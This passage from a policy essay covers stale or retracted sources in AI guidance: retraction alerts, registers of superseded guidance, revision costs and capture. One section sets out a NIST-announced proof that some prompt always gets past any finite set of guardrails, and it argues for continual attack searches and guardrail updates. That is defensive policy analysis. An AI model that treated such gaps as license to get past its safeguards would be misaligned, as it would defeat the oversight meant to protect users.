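Lack of awareness was still a problem, as 80.6% of the 15,667 people who answered a survey question in the email had not known about the retractions. A likely explanation for the result is that the emails reached people who had already cited the paper, while most new citations come from other researchers. DeVito and colleagues also suggest that warnings in reference software may already be having an effect. Those warnings would have reached researchers in both groups, leaving less for the emails to improve.

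In *Effect of Alerting Authors of Systematic Reviews and Guidelines*, Avenell, Bolland and colleagues tested alerts on people whose reviews and guidelines had cited retracted trials and may directly affect medical care. They emailed these people and in some cases also told the journal. The Publication Plan's *Retracted papers are we doing enough to put discredited research to rest* (2023) reports that just over half of those contacted replied. Of those who replied, 80% either didn't know what to do or had no plans to amend their work. Some said that the publication was too old or that they had no time to redo the analysis. So only about one in ten of those contacted may have intended to make a correction.

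Retractions also tend to come late. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* describes a study of clinical trial reports, some of which journals had retracted or marked with a warning. The notices appeared an average of five years after publication, around when citations peaked. Citations then fell at a similar rate whether or not a paper had a notice.

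These results suggest checking references during writing, when a correction takes minutes. A policy office could repeat the check just before publication and once a year afterward. The yearly check needs a named person with time to correct the document, or the office will probably make the same excuses that Avenell and colleagues received. No trial appears to have tested such checks on policy documents.

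### Checking references to guidance

Software can already check research papers because they have DOIs and publishers report many retractions. For guidance, someone would first have to build a register that gives each document's names, status, dates and successor. The entry for SR 11-7, the old bank guidance, would list every name the three agencies used for it, so that software could recognize them all. It would also record that the agencies had canceled the whole document.

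The software should flag citations for the writer to review rather than delete them. Suppose a report has 200 references and the software finds six to withdrawn documents. Four may describe past policy correctly, one may borrow a technical argument, and one may treat a revoked order as current law. A person can review these six quickly. If the software flagged 60, most of them harmless, writers would soon ignore it.

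A register of superseded guidance would be easy to use but would need constant upkeep. It would also miss copied text, such as the 10^26 threshold in state laws that don't cite Biden's order.

### What does NIST's proof show?

On June 9, 2026, NIST announced a mathematical proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. The proof is about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from producing forbidden content.

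*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) extends a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of mathematical rules of a certain kind leaves some true statements unprovable. Adding one of those statements as a new rule still leaves others unprovable. Vassilev showed that, similarly, some prompt will get through any finite set of guardrails. A developer can block that prompt with another guardrail, but a different prompt will get through the new set.

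A developer therefore can't truthfully promise that a fixed set of guardrails will stop every attack, and a buyer shouldn't treat one passed security test as permanent approval. Unlike a benchmark score, this conclusion won't go out of date when a better model appears, because the proof covers every finite set of guardrails.

The proof does not show how many dangerous prompts exist, how hard they are to find, or whether a company should test every day or every month. Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks, continuously updating guardrails, and preparing to limit damage and recover quickly. He hopes to make attacks cost more than attackers can afford. The strategy is sensible, but its success depends on each side's costs, which the proof doesn't address.

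An instruction to "search for new attacks every week and fix what you find" could stay the same for ten years while the guardrails changed hundreds of times. The proof is therefore not evidence that governments must keep rewriting their guidance.

### The case against constant revision

Every revision costs companies money, even if it improves the guidance. Suppose 300 companies each spend $20,000 to read a new edition, change their procedures and retrain staff. Four revisions a year would cost them $24 million in total. Combining the changes into one annual edition would probably cost much less, because each company would go through the process only once. Living guidelines reduce this cost only if companies can easily see which recommendations have changed and whether the changes affect them.

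Frequent changes can also be unfair to those who built a system around the previous edition. Canada therefore gave departments time to adapt when its amendments took effect on April 25, 2023. They had six months to bring new systems into line and a year for existing ones. But people affected by an old system had to wait a year for better protection. An agency could set a shorter period for a serious danger.

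An industry or political group may also gain control of the revision process, a problem known as capture. Large companies can send experts to every consultation, while a small charity may manage only one every few years, so more revisions could give the best-funded participants more influence. Governments can also use a revision to remove material they dislike, as the White House asked NIST to do with the AI RMF.

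Guidance that is rarely revised can also be captured, because a company that benefits from the current text only has to delay the next one. Publishers can make capture harder by giving reasons for each change and replacing panel members regularly. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* mentions rotating panels and reviews by outside experts as ways to keep guidelines current, and both could also limit the influence of any one group. There is little evidence on whether frequently or rarely revised guidance is easier to capture.

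The evidence may also be too weak to justify a change. Canada's reviewers had only five published assessments to learn from. METR considered its February 2026 data on programmers unreliable, so an agency that replaced an outdated claim with the new 18% figure would still have lacked good evidence.

A review can leave guidance unchanged. NICE's staff recorded a decision of "no update" when new evidence did not justify one. Publishing such decisions with a date and a reason would show readers that someone had checked the advice recently. The METR case could have led to a short note that the old result probably no longer applied and that nobody yet had a reliable new figure.

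The amount of evidence an agency requires should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. It could recommend an extra safety test on fairly weak evidence if the test is cheap and easy to drop later. It should require stronger evidence before it removes a safeguard against a catastrophe or makes thousands of companies rebuild their systems.

Publishers can avoid much of the conflict between stability and speed by separating lasting duties from technical details. A general duty to test for dangerous abilities could stay in a framework for many years, while the recommended tests go in an appendix that experts review every six months. Companies could then plan around the duty while the tests kept up with the models. The appendix would need its own transition periods, especially if a law refers to its latest version.

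### Which method fits which problem?

| How old guidance persists | Most suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A law names a dated edition | Scheduled review by a named official | The official may be late or lack the power to change the law |
| A law adopts each new version, including political changes | Review triggered by each revision, before it takes effect | Useful corrections also have to wait |
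| A law copies a threshold or definition | Scheduled review, with a power to amend | A citation check won't find copied text |
| An agency removes guidance without explanation | A public register of each document's status | Someone has to find out what the removal meant |
| A replacement leaves a gap | Temporary guidance with an expiry date | It may lapse before permanent guidance is ready |
| Old test results support claims about current AI | Regular evidence updates, with important tests rerun on new models | The documents that cite the old results stay the same |
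| Contracts and templates repeat old clauses | A reference check when staff update a template or renew a contract | Changing a signed contract may cost money |
| Policy papers cite retracted research | Automatic checks before publication and every year afterward | Many discredited papers have no retraction notice |
| Guidelines rely on reviews that include discredited studies | Living guidelines that record the evidence for each recommendation | Tracing and reanalyzing the evidence takes skilled staff |
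| A company changes a policy that governments still cite | Review triggered by the company's change | Officials have to learn of the change first |
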